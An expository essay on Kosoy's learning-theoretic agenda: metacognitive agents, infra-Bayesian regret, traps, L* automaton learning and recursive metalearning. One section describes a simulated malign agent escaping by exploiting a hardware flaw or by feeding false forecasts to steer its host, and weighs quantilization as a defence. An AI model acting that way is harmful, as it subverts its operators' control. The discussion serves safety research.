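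This toy example fits Kosoy's definitions, though it is not her own. Every evening an agent chooses between a left and a right door. A program, different each evening, outputs "left" or "right". The door it names holds a reward of 1, and the other is empty. Running the program first causes a delay that reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent's metalaw specifies how the reward depends on the program's output but allows every distribution over that output. An agent that always goes left is guaranteed nothing, since "Murphy", the imagined opponent, can pick universes in which the programs output "right". Tossing a fair coin that Murphy cannot foresee guarantees 0.5 on average. Running the program guarantees 0.9, and no policy guarantees more.

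Kosoy derives one ordinary law by deleting the facts about programs:

$$\Lambda_{\mathrm{marg}}=(\mathrm{pr}_0\circ\mathrm{pr}_{-\Gamma})_*\circ\Lambda$$

Here pr₋Γ removes the computational universe from each outcome, and pr₀ removes everything that passed between the core and its computer. The star means that we add the probabilities of outcomes that become identical after these deletions. The resulting marginal law covers only the doors and the rewards. The best policy that deals only with those tosses the coin and gets 0.5, so an agent that never switches on its computer would have no regret. Kosoy notes that the marginal law is typically no harder to learn than the metalaw, but that learning it is a much weaker achievement, because an agent that can query its computer can guarantee itself more.

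The other ordinary law assumes that the agent knows τ*, the true computational universe:

$$\Lambda_{\mathrm{omni}}=\mathrm{pr}_{0*}(\Lambda\mid\tau^*),\qquad \Theta\mid\tau^*=\{\theta\mid\tau^*\;:\;\theta\in\arg\max_{\Theta}\Pr[\tau^*]\}$$

To condition a credal set Θ on τ*, Kosoy keeps only the distributions in Θ that give τ* the highest probability, and conditions each on τ* in the usual way. In the toy case, Θ includes a distribution that is certain of the true outputs, so that distribution is kept. Under it, the agent knows the right door every evening without running anything, and the best policy gets 1.

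| Law | Best guarantee per evening | Loss per evening if the agent tosses a coin | Loss per evening if the agent runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal law | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Metalaw | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Omniscient law | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

After 1,000 evenings, an agent that always runs the program is 100 behind the omniscient policy. If the outputs follow no pattern it could learn, it cannot close this gap, so no bound of the required kind exists. Kosoy observes that demanding one anyway leads back to agents like AIXI. A real agent can meet the standard set by the metalaw, but an agent that ignores its computer fails it.

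The standard also depends on what the agent can learn. If its metalaw guarantees that "left" has a probability of at least 0.95, the agent can guarantee a reward of 0.95 by going left without running the program. This is more than the 0.9 guaranteed by running it, so the marginal law and the metalaw give the same figure. If the guaranteed probability is only 0.7, the marginal law gives 0.7 and the metalaw gives 0.9. The difference between the two figures is how much the computer adds to the agent's guaranteed reward.

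The two reductions matter when the core and envelope together count as the agent and only its success in the outside world is at issue. If the computer counted as part of the environment, they would be unnecessary, because regret for the metalaw would be ordinary regret in an environment that contains a computer. Kosoy adds that a very general theorem lets theorists write almost any performance requirement as an infra-Bayesian law, so they could in principle write a metacognitive bound that way too. But the laws would be so peculiar that people would be unlikely to guess them without starting from metacognitive agents. Her case rests on the definitions and a short informal argument, and she gives no algorithm that satisfies such a bound.

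### One mistake that lasts forever

An agent that picks the wrong door tonight gets another chance tomorrow. If some mistakes are permanent, even the ordinary regret bound can be impossible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows this with two environments. In one, action A leads to a good state and action B to a bad state, and the agent can never leave either. In the other environment, A and B have changed places. Suppose the good state pays 1 per step and the bad state 0, and the two environments are equally likely. If the agent takes A with probability a, its expected regret is

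$$\tfrac12(1-a)T+\tfrac12\,a\,T=\tfrac{T}{2}$$

The probability a drops out, so every policy loses half a point per step forever. The agent learns which environment it is in only by making the choice it needed that information for.

Ordinary regret bounds already weaken as mistakes get harder to undo. They typically grow with the *diameter* of the environment, which is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. If recovering from a mistake takes ten years, such a bound is of little use to an agent that will run for five. A trap is the limiting case, in which the agent can never recover. Other agents make mistakes harder to undo because they remember them. For example, a customer will remember a smashed parcel even after the delivery firm replaces it.

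An agent can sometimes learn despite a trap. If a sign in front of the two actions shows which is safe, the agent can read it first and lose only the time that takes. In other cases, the agent can learn only part of the truth. Suppose the delivery firm moves to a new city that is either hilly or flat, and must also make a permanent choice between A and B with no clue to which is ruinous. The firm cannot learn which of these four possible environments it is in without risking ruin, but it can learn about the hills by driving. Kosoy suggests regrouping the prior to match what can be learned, in this case into "hilly, with even odds on A and B" and "flat, with even odds on A and B". A regrouping is good if an agent told the right group at the start would do no better in the long run than one that had to find it out. Regret relative to the groups can then grow more slowly than T, although regret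 relative to the four environments cannot.

Another approach in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the *expanding safety envelope*, starts from actions that the designer knows to be safe. (This envelope is unrelated to the agent's computer.) Trying those actions may reveal that others are safe, and trying these may reveal still more. The agent must eventually do as well as the best policy that uses only actions it could discover to be safe in this way. The approach needs at least one action known to be safe at the start, which the choice between A and B does not provide. Also, with a rich prior, the agent can establish only approximately that a new action is safe.

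A designer could ask for *Bayes-optimality*, the highest expected reward under the prior, instead of low regret. This requirement still makes sense when there are traps. With A and B, either action is Bayes-optimal, and no agent could do better without further information. But Bayes-optimality guarantees only a good average over the prior, and it is very hard to compute.

### Why planning around traps is hard

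If every mistake can be undone, an agent can plan roughly and correct itself later. In her forum post *Computational Complexity of RL with Traps*, Kosoy notes that posterior sampling then approaches Bayes-optimal reward in the long run. It runs in polynomial time if the prior is an explicit list of Markov decision processes. In practice, such a list covers a few small environments.

Even that modest result fails when there are traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that it is then NP-hard to find a policy that even comes close to Bayes-optimal, and that this holds when the prior contains only a few hypotheses, each with few states and no randomness. A polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

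Irreversible decisions can make planning computationally hard even when each possible world is simple. Suppose a delivery firm must permanently accept or refuse each of 30 contracts. There are 100 equally likely worlds. In each of them, the firm survives if it got at least one of three particular decisions right, for example if it accepted contract 4, refused contract 9 or accepted contract 22. Otherwise it goes bankrupt, and it learns nothing until it has made all 30 decisions. For any set of decisions, the firm can quickly count the worlds in which it would survive, but there are about a billion sets. Deciding whether any set would let the firm survive in every world is an instance of 3-satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. If the firm could change its decisions whenever they turned out badly, it would not need to solve this problem.

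Kosoy leaves open whether Bayesian planning is harder still, which would make good approximations less likely. Computer scientists outside her programme have found similar obstacles in related problems. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studies an agent that knows every possible environment exactly but not which one it faces. Planning to reach a set of targets is NP-hard for this agent, even when it can never return to an earlier state and stays at a target once it arrives.

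Brice and Chatterjee (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, study an agent that sees only part of its situation and must plan for a fixed number of steps, while an adversary chooses the environment. This is close to planning against Murphy. They prove the problem PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly enormous amounts of time. This hardness result concerns the worst case, and an agent may often face easier cases. They also show that the agent may have to randomise, but that with n environments it never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies (the coin toss at the doors mixes two). Their algorithm clearly outperforms the only earlier one on standard test problems.

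### Planning with a simpler description

Kosoy's proposal for traps relies on this possibility. She has published it only as a sketch of a simplified model. The model starts with a prior ζ that contains traps and that no agent could fully learn. However, ζ(h), the probabilities of the next observation after any history h, is easy to calculate.

Suppose a delivery firm works in the mountains, where a van that slides off the pass can't be recovered. The firm starts with two equally likely models of the winter roads. Its records had a probability of 0.09 under model 1 and 0.01 under model 2, so the models now have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the probability of ice on the pass tomorrow is 0.2 under model 1 and 0.6 under model 2, then it is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 under ζ(h). Prediction is this simple even for priors that make planning intractable.

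The agent then treats ζ(h) as a program it can run on its computer and form beliefs about. It feeds in invented histories, including disastrous ones, and looks for a description of the results that is much simpler than ζ. Kosoy calls such a description a *metahypothesis*. In the mountains, the agent might find that vans never slide off a road that was gritted the same day, whichever model is true. A finite-state machine that tracks which roads have fresh grit could then mark the safe actions. The description can leave everything else open, as a credal set does. At this stage the agent doesn't have to weigh the danger of a risky action against what it might learn, because any vans it loses are simulated.

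Next, the agent plans using the description instead of the full prior. It drives only on gritted roads and learns from experience which are fastest. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which exploring loses some reward, but the description guarantees that the loss is not lasting. The agent only has to solve the planning problem defined by the description, which is easier than the intractable one for ζ.

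In the simplest version, the agent finishes all its simulations before it acts. Kosoy thinks it more realistic for the agent to keep simulating while it acts, using its current posterior rather than the original prior. After a month of weather reports, the firm may have ruled out every model in which the old bridge ices over. A new round of simulations would then show that the bridge is safe too. She calls the resulting guarantees "opportunistic". If the posterior ever allows a useful simple description, the agent should be able to exploit it from then on.

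The guarantee has to be conditional in this way. The sketch applies to the firm with 30 contracts, because predictions under its prior are easy to calculate. If the sketch always led to a nearly optimal plan in polynomial time, it would also solve 3-satisfiability. So for some priors, a useful description must be missing, too hard to find, or too hard to plan with. Kosoy does not say how often this would happen in realistic cases, or how much reward an agent would lose by planning with a description instead of the full prior. She believes efficient learning is probably possible if the descriptions are small finite-state models that meet suitable assumptions, but she has not proved it.

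Rare traps are a further difficulty. If a van is lost on one van-day in a million, 10,000 simulated van-days have only about a 1% chance of including a loss, but a fleet of 1,000 vans that drives every day for ten years would lose three or four on average. An agent that only samples histories at random could therefore accept a description that is false in the cases that matter. It would have to search for disasters on purpose, and a proof would have to show that its search is thorough enough.

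### When running a program is a risk

All of this assumes that the agent can run its simulations safely. Kosoy's most serious exception is a simulated malign agent that escapes. Such an agent could arise without a deliberate attack, because a good simulation of a city contains people and firms with plans of their own, and they are more capable when the simulation is more faithful. One of them might work out that it is inside a simulation and use a hardware flaw to change the computer running it. It might also act through the program's output, for example by producing false forecasts that lead the core to send the vans somewhere useful to the simulated agent.

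A core that gives such side effects a probability of zero can never learn of them, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If its schedules changed every time it ran a certain program, it would have to attribute the change to something else. Giving side effects a small positive probability allows the core to learn of them, but then the choice between A and B also arises inside the computer. Running a program may be the only way for the agent to find out whether it is dangerous.

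It is also not enough for most programs to be harmless, because the sketch for traps calls for a great many runs. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of permanent harm, the total risk is about 1% over 10,000 runs and 63% over a million. The sketch therefore needs an assumption about the total risk over the agent's lifetime.

Kosoy connects her suggestion to randomise the code with *quantilization*, Jessica Taylor's idea that an agent should choose at random from some top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best. Suppose one in a billion ways of writing a program sets off a hardware flaw. An agent that picks at random from the 1% of versions it likes best will set off the flaw with a probability of at most one in ten million, even if it prefers the dangerous versions. This would help against attacks that depend on the exact code, but not against the false forecasts,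 because every version of the program produces the same output. Kosoy also expects that a prior which allows for side effects might make an agent less capable, though nobody can yet estimate by how much.

### The regret bounds that exist

The proved results concern simpler agents. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies a bandit problem in which each action has an unknown credal set, a set of probability distributions over outcomes. In every round the agent chooses an action, and an adversary then chooses a distribution from that action's set. Regret measures how far the agent's reward falls short of the most that an agent who knew the sets could guarantee. When the hypotheses are linear constraints on the outcomes, she proved an upper bound on regret that grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds.

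Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended this to a general theory. Their hypotheses, which they call models, assign a credal set M(a) to each action a. If f^M(a) is the worst expected reward that M allows for a, the regret is

$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\models M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\bowtie\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big)$$

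The maximum covers every environment θ that stays within M, including those that react to the agent's past actions. Several models can be true at once, and if one guarantees 0.6 per round and another 0.8, an agent with low regret must earn about 0.8. Appel and Kosoy chose this standard partly because a common alternative, regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, can grow exponentially with episode length.

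Their algorithm combines an estimator, which predicts the outcome of each action, with a rule for choosing actions. Write M̄ for the estimator's current predictions. The rule picks a probability distribution p over actions to minimise

$$\max_{M}\Big(\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[f^{\bar M}(a)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\Big)$$

or a closely related quantity. The first two terms measure how much more reward M guarantees than the agent now expects to get. The last term measures how strongly the results of its actions would count against M, and γ sets the exchange rate between reward and evidence. The distance D from M̄(a) to M(a) is zero if the prediction lies within M's credal set. A model is therefore costly only if it guarantees more than the agent expects to earn and the agent's actions would not test it. Regret stays low if the minimum is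 small and the estimator is good.

A good estimator must avoid both contradicting a true model and overestimating reward. Suppose a true model guarantees at least 0.7 from some action, the action always yields 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model, so the estimator counts as perfectly accurate, but the agent keeps expecting more reward than it gets. Appel and Kosoy address this by running the estimator as a prediction market, an idea partly inspired by logical induction. One bettor for each model makes money if the predictions stray from that model while it is true, and a pessimistic bettor makes money if they are too high. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never grows, which limits both errors.

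For the linear bandits, their bound grows with the dimension of the hypothesis space, while Kosoy's earlier bound grew with the square of the dimension. For reinforcement learning in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, they obtain regret of order √(H²S³AT) over T episodes, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This partly achieves the extension to full reinforcement learning that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed as open. An earlier bound by other researchers grew as T^(2/3). The new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, ignoring constants and after adjusting for different assumptions about the size of the rewards. With ten states and four actions, this threshold is 40 million episodes.

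These bounds limit the reward an agent loses while learning, but not the computation it needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a linear case in which a polynomial-time algorithm also achieves regret of order √T. Actions and outcomes there are points in two balls, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of action and average outcome it has learned to expect. It plays the action with the best worst case, with a penalty for outcomes outside the ellipsoid, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the results depart far enough from it. The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with T.

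Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. Finding the best action is then hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example in which planning is easy but learning is hard. It remains open whether the episodic setting of Appel and Kosoy has a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T.

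A metacognitive agent needs more than these theorems provide. In the bandit and episodic settings every round starts afresh, so a van lost on Monday is available again on Tuesday. The theorems therefore do not cover traps that outlast an episode. They also do not deal explicitly with programs, though a designer could represent a small set of programs by making each computational universe a separate model. Thirty programs with one-bit outputs give about a billion universes. The market's accuracy bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is about 21, so the agent would not need much data. But the market would have to keep an account for each of the billion bettors, and each additional program would double the number of accounts.

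## Learning about programs from few runs and using the results to learn better

The route planner runs a few small programs to draw conclusions about programs that are too slow to run. It can't do this if it treats every possible assignment of outputs as a separate hypothesis. Given thirty programs and no assumption about how their outputs are related, it could run twenty-nine and still have no information about the output of the thirtieth. Its hypotheses must relate the outputs of different programs, and they must be few enough or structured enough for the agent to search.

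According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a suitable class of hypotheses should favour those with short descriptions and be rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world. The agent should be able to find a good policy for each hypothesis in polynomial time and, if there are no traps, to learn which hypothesis is true quickly and with low regret. These requirements are hard to meet together. A hypothesis that lists every state of the world is easy to work with, but a world of 40 objects with two states each has about a trillion states. Programs are rich enough, but they can run forever, and Kosoy suggests that capping their running time may work badly because such caps have nothing to do with how programs are built from parts.

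### Small machines as hypotheses about programs

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on that symbol and its current state. Its output depends on the state it finishes in. It cannot run forever, because it stops when the input ends.

Kosoy considers automata a natural class of hypotheses about programs, especially *tree automata*, which process nested expressions from the inside out. For example, if the programs are sums and products of whole numbers, a tree automaton with two states, "odd" and "even", can predict whether the output of any program is odd. For (123456789 × 987654321) + 5, it combines odd × odd into odd, then odd + odd into even, without computing the number. Its table has eight entries, four for sums and four for products, and works for expressions of any length. As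 a hypothesis about Γ, the set of computational universes, this automaton fixes the last binary digit of every output and leaves the other digits open.

Some automata are enormous but easy to describe. Suppose a program outputs 1 when the number of a's in its input is divisible by each of the first ten primes (2 through 29). Ten counters with a total of 129 states can check this. A single automaton needs 6,469,693,230 states, one for each remainder it has to distinguish.

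*String machines* are meant for cases like this. They come from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures compose, and they let a designer assemble automata and similar devices from diagrams of smaller parts. One version can build any Turing machine, so it is as powerful as programs in general, but it can be restricted in natural ways. Unlike a cap on running time, such a restriction would limit how the parts fit together. Kosoy leaves open which restriction strikes the right balance. The computation needed to evaluate a string machine may also depend on more than the size of its description, for example on how deeply its diagrams are nested.

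### Learning an automaton by asking

Learning automata is hard for an agent that cannot choose its evidence. Given a fixed list of inputs and outputs, finding the smallest automaton that fits them is NP-hard, and Kosoy calls the field infamous for its impossibility results. The main exception is L\*, an algorithm from Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), where the learner can make two kinds of query. It can run the unknown automaton on any input. It can also propose a complete automaton as a hypothesis and, if the hypothesis is false, receive a counterexample, an input on which the two automata give different outputs.

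Each kind of query has a weakness by itself. A learner that could only propose hypotheses might try the automata one by one until it reached the right one, but this could take far too long. A learner that could only run the program would have trouble if the program output 1 on just one string of 20 bits, its password. An automaton with 22 states describes this program exactly, yet *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves that a learner may need 2²⁰ − 1 runs, about a million, to find the string. A learner that can also propose "the output is always 0" needs only that one query, because the only possible counterexample is the password.

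L\* tells states apart by adding the same ending to two strings. If some ending gives different outputs, the strings must lead to different states. If no ending does, they can share a state, and the smallest correct automaton has exactly one state for each group of strings that can share. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each string it has examined and a column for each ending that has proved useful.

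Consider a family of programs, one for each string of a's and b's. The program for a string outputs 1 when the number of a's is divisible by 3 and 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't know this rule, but it can run any program in the family.

The agent first runs the empty string, which outputs 1, then "a", which outputs 0, and "b", which outputs 1. The string "a" must therefore lead to a new state, while "b" seems to lead back to the start. Next the agent runs "aa" and "ab". Both output 0, so both seem to lead to the same state as "a". The agent now has a two-state automaton that starts in a state with output 1, moves to a state with output 0 at the first a, and stays there. Its hypothesis is that a program outputs 1 when its string contains no a's.

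The string "aaa" refutes the hypothesis, which predicts 0 when the output is 1. The algorithm adds "aaa" and its beginnings, "a" and "aa", to the table. The hypothesis put "a" and "aa" in one state, but adding "a" to each gives "aa" and "aaa", which have different outputs. The ending "a" therefore separates them, so the algorithm adds a column for it.

| String | Output | Output after one more a |
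|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | 1 |
| aaa | 1 | 0 |

The rows for the empty string and "aaa" match, so these strings share a state. The table has three different rows, so the new hypothesis has three states. The agent finds that adding a b to each string leaves its row the same, so in the new automaton each b changes nothing, and each a moves one step around a cycle of the three states. The automaton is correct for every string, and the agent has used the outputs of only 14 strings, including the counterexample. Maler and Mens, in lecture slides on the algorithm, take only the separating ending from each counterexample, which would reduce the total here to 11.

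The algorithm always finishes, because every counterexample forces at least one new state and the hypothesis never has more states than the smallest correct automaton. This limit holds because the agent separates two strings only when it has seen an ending that requires it. If the smallest correct automaton has n states, the agent sees at most n − 1 counterexamples. The Oxford lecture notes *DFA Learning* state that the number of queries is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

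For two symbols and counterexamples of length m or less, the table has at most 3n(n + m(n − 1)) entries. With 100 states and counterexamples of up to 100 symbols, that is 3 million entries, far fewer than the roughly 10⁴³⁰ ways to write down an automaton of this size that a blind search would face. But if each entry took an hour-long run, filling the table would take more than 300 years. This is an upper limit, but the agent would still do better to learn from members of the family that finish quickly.

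A learner can also get more than one bit from each run. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, study parsers, the parts of programs that check whether an input is valid. A parser that rejects an input usually reports where the error occurred, so the learner can tell whether the input might become valid if extended. Their version of L\* uses this information. They prove that it always needs fewer queries than the original if some invalid inputs cannot be extended into valid ones, which is true of most practical languages. It also learned a range of practical languages accurately by only running the parser, without a source of counterexamples.

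### Replacing the counterexamples

The planner is in the same position, since its computer can run programs but cannot tell it whether a hypothesis is true of all of them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests two substitutes. If the agent knows how likely it is to meet each program, it can test its hypothesis on programs drawn at random with those probabilities. Angluin worked out how many tests this takes. Let ε be the error rate the agent will tolerate and δ the chance it accepts of ending with something worse. It should test its i-th hypothesis on

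$$q_i=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

random inputs. If the hypothesis fails a test, the failure serves as the counterexample, and if it passes them all, the agent stops. A hypothesis that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs passes all q_i tests with a probability of at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i}\le e^{-\varepsilon q_i}\le\frac{\delta}{2^i}$$

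These probabilities sum to δ(1/2 + 1/4 + …) = δ over all i, so the total risk stays within the limit however many hypotheses the agent goes through.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis faces up to 369 tests and the second up to 439. In the worked case, if the test strings are ten symbols long and each symbol is equally likely to be a or b, the two-state hypothesis is wrong about 340 of the 1,024 possible strings. It will typically fail within a few tests, and the three-state hypothesis will then pass all 439. Even a hundredth hypothesis would face at most 7,232 tests.

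This guarantee allows rare errors. The hypothesis that the password program always outputs 0 is wrong on one string in a million, and random tests will almost certainly not detect the error. By Angluin's standard, the hypothesis is a success because its error rate is far below ε. For a delivery firm, however, the exceptional input might be the evening when the mountain pass ices over, and random testing would miss it just as random simulation misses rare traps.

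Instead of testing in advance, the agent can use its current hypothesis to predict the output of each program as it is asked about it, and then find out the correct output. Each wrong prediction gives it a counterexample, so an agent that uses L\* makes at most n − 1 mistakes. In the three-state case, it makes at most one, because its first hypothesis already has two states. Angluin credits Nick Littlestone with this link between counterexamples and mistakes. The bound does not depend on how likely each question is, and it holds even if an opponent picks the questions.

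Learners can get a mistake bound without any structure in the hypotheses. Angluin describes a learner that lists every hypothesis and predicts whatever most of the remaining ones predict, so each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining. For the 10⁴³⁰ automata with 100 states, this learner makes at most 1,428 mistakes, but no computer could store the list. L\* makes at most 99 and needs to store only its table, though it can also run programs of its choice between questions. Structure in the hypotheses thus removes the obstacle that made a separate account for every computational universe impractical.

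A mistake bound limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but not when it makes them. The last one could come after ten years, on the evening when a mistake costs the most money. The agent also has to find out the correct outputs. If a program is too slow to run, the agent can do this only if it can infer them from what it observes, as when the vans' earnings show which route was better.

Both substitutes assume that some automaton is correct. Suppose a program outputs 1 when its string has as many a's as b's. Checking this requires storing the difference between the two counts, which has no limit, so no finite automaton can do it. L\* would keep adding states forever. An agent that studies programs in general will meet such cases, because no computable hypothesis is right about all programs. Kosoy therefore wants automata that represent credal sets and leave some outputs open, but Angluin's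 theorem does not cover such hypotheses.

### From predictions to plans

An agent that predicted programs well would still have to turn its predictions into actions. Kosoy asks whether the same kind of learning could produce good plans, and identifies three requirements. The agent must be able to sample efficiently from its prior over the world. Each hypothesis about programs must translate into a simplified version of that prior for which the agent can find the best plan. And whenever the plan does worse under the true prior than the hypothesis predicted, the agent must be able to extract a counterexample. Under these conditions, a plan that falls short can serve as the counterexample in L\*. Kosoy assumes these conditions and does not prove that realistic priors satisfy them.

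The last assumption looks the most demanding. Suppose the planner's hypothesis about its traffic programs predicts that it will earn 95 an evening, but its simulations earn only 80. The hypothesis must be wrong somewhere, but L\* needs a particular program whose output the planner got wrong, and the plan may rest on thousands of predictions. The planner can check the predictions about programs that take little compute to run. If the fault lies in a program it cannot run, or in many small errors of probability, the planner may be unable to find it.

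*L\*-based learning of Markov decision processes* extends L\* to environments in which the learner's actions have random effects, first with a perfect teacher and then by sampling the system's behaviour. It requires that each observation, together with the action before it, determines the next state. The algorithm produces a model of the environment, which the learner must still use to plan its actions. Kosoy also speculates that, when a prior takes too much computation to sample, an agent might learn an automaton that predicts the growing sequence of results it sees as it gets more computing time. She has not worked this out.

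Query learning also needs to take account of how hypotheses are written. Existing theorems bound the number of queries by the number of states, so they are useless for the automaton with 6 billion states, even though ten small counters describe it. Kosoy wants the number of queries to depend instead on the length of the description in the language of string machines, and lists this as an open direction. String machines that are not equivalent to any finite automaton would need a new theory.

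### Learning how to learn

An agent that has studied one family of programs should learn the next one faster. Suppose the planner has learned that every program of a certain type outputs 1 exactly when the number of a's is divisible by some number k from 2 to 10, and that k varies from family to family. For a new family, it can run "aa", "aaa" and so on, and the first string that outputs 1 gives it k. It needs at most eight runs, because k must be 10 if none of the strings from two to nine a's outputs 1. Without this knowledge, L\* needed 14 outputs even when k was 3.

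Kosoy generalises this in a forum note on an idea from a talk she gave in 2023. She presents it as a formalisation of recursive self-improvement, or more exactly *recursive metalearning*. The agent has a class H of hypotheses, each a credal set over Γ, and a function C that measures the complexity of a hypothesis. Each hypothesis Θ has a prior over its refinements, the more specific hypotheses within it. In the example, Θ is the claim that all the families count a's this way, and its prior might give each of the nine values of k a probability of 1/9. Some program must produce these priors, so that the agent can form beliefs about them as it does about any other program's output.

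Working out everything such a prior implies may take far too long. Kosoy therefore wants the agent to be able to refer to a belief without computing it. Let φ be a program whose output describes a belief about what programs output. The agent should be able to adopt the hypothesis "the belief that φ describes is true" before running φ. But φ is one of these programs, so its output may describe a belief about φ itself.

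Suppose there are only two computational universes, which differ in what φ outputs. In universe 1, φ describes a belief that gives universe 1 a probability of 0.2. In universe 2, it describes a belief that gives universe 1 a probability of 0.9. Write x for the agent's own probability of universe 1. If the agent takes the belief φ describes in each universe and averages according to how likely the universes are, then x must satisfy

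$$x=0.2x+0.9(1-x)$$

The only solution is x = 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53. The agent can hold this belief consistently even though φ's output depends on the thing the belief is about.

The same calculation can be written for any program φ. Let υ(φ) be the credal set that φ describes in universe υ, and let ΔΓ be the set of probability distributions over Γ. The hypothesis that φ's belief is true is then

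$$[\varphi]=\Big\{\theta\in\Delta\Gamma:\ \theta\in\sum_{\upsilon\in\Gamma}\theta(\upsilon)\,\upsilon(\varphi)\Big\}$$

with an integral in place of the sum if Γ is infinite. To form the sum, one picks a distribution from each credal set and averages them with weights θ(υ), in every possible way. The members of [φ] are *fixed points*, distributions that the averaging can return unchanged.

Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one fixed point exists. The theorem applies to a map that takes each point of a compact convex set to a non-empty, closed and convex subset of that set. If the map's graph is also closed, which rules out certain jumps, some point belongs to its own image. The set of fixed points is closed and convex, so it is a credal set and can serve as a hypothesis.

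Paradoxical programs do not cause a contradiction here. Suppose φ describes certainty that universe 1 is false if universe 1 is true, and certainty that it is true if it is false. The equation becomes x = 1 − x, so x = 1/2. An agent that used only the belief φ describes in the likelier universe would alternate between 0 and 1 forever, but averaging over the universes prevents this. Suppose instead that φ describes whichever universe is true. The equation is then x = x, so every probability is a fixed point and the hypothesis does not constrain which universe is true. A credal set can represent this, while a single distribution would have to favour one answer arbitrarily. The theorem guarantees only that [φ] has a consistent meaning, so what φ describes may still be false, and the agent has to learn whether it is.

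With this construction, each hypothesis Θ gets a *metahypothesis*, M(Θ), which lets the agent refer to the prior that Θ carries and use it in further learning. Kosoy then calls an agent recursively metalearning if it meets two conditions. It must have a good enough regret bound for its hypothesis class and the associated priors, and this bound may depend on the complexity C. The class must also contain the metahypothesis of each of its members, at a moderate cost in complexity:

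$$M(\Theta)\in H\quad\text{and}\quad C(M(\Theta))\le\alpha(C(\Theta))\quad\text{for every }\Theta\in H$$

where α is some slowly growing function, such as a polynomial. If Θ is true, the agent should then be able to learn Θ and also learn to use it when it learns other things.

This defines a goal but gives no algorithm. Kosoy does not say exactly how good the regret bound has to be, and she has not shown that any practical agent meets both conditions. The conditions may also conflict. A small class such as the tree automata is easier to learn, but the class must be large enough to express claims about its own priors, and a claim that a complicated program describes a true belief may not fit in a small automaton.

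The choice of α also matters, because metahypotheses have metahypotheses of their own. Kosoy's definition allows α to square its input or only add 10 to it. If Θ has complexity 20 and α squares its input, the first metahypothesis may have complexity 400 and the next 160,000, so the guarantee could become useless after two rounds of learning to learn. If α only added 10, the complexities would be 30 and 40, and the agent could keep improving its learning for many rounds.

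### Whether there is always more to learn

How far such an agent could improve depends partly on how much structure there is to find. Mathematics seems infinitely rich to Kosoy, in that there is always more interesting structure to discover. She takes the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem as some support for this intuition, but they do not make it precise, and in another note she tries to state a theorem that would do so.

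She fixes a natural class of hypotheses about programs, such as a variety of tree automata that represent credal sets. A hypothesis Θ counts as true if it contains some distribution θ from which the true computational universe looks like a random sample. She would define "looks like" using a limited version of *Martin-Löf randomness*. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every computable statistical test, and the limited version would use only tests that a machine with bounded computing power can run.

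Her simplest proposal is that every true hypothesis has a true refinement with at least one more bit of information. This certainly holds, since no computable hypothesis describes the true universe completely. But it holds trivially, because one can run a program whose output Θ does not determine and add the answer to the hypothesis. Doing so memorises the output rather than discovering structure.

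She then asks for a refinement that contains infinitely many more bits. This requirement is meaningful for ordinary sequences. Suppose the bit at position n depends only on how many times 2 divides n. Then the bits at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on are all equal, as are those at 2, 6, 10 and so on, and those at 4, 12, 20 and so on. An automaton can capture any one of these regularities and gain infinitely many bits from it. But if the value for each group follows no computable rule, no automaton can capture them all.

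For programs, memorisation also satisfies the stronger requirement. There are infinitely many programs of the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, output 0; otherwise …", with different instructions after "otherwise". Once a hypothesis can recognise this form, adding the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 is enough to determine the output of all of them.

Kosoy's third version compares what a refinement contains with what the agent could get from observations alone. For every true hypothesis Θ, there should be a true refinement Ξ ⊆ Θ such that conditioning Θ on a finite set of observations never produces a refinement of Ξ. She allows two ways of conditioning on an observation A. The agent may keep only the distributions in Θ that give A a probability of at least some p > 0, or, if every distribution in Θ gives A a positive probability, it may update each of them on A in the usual way.

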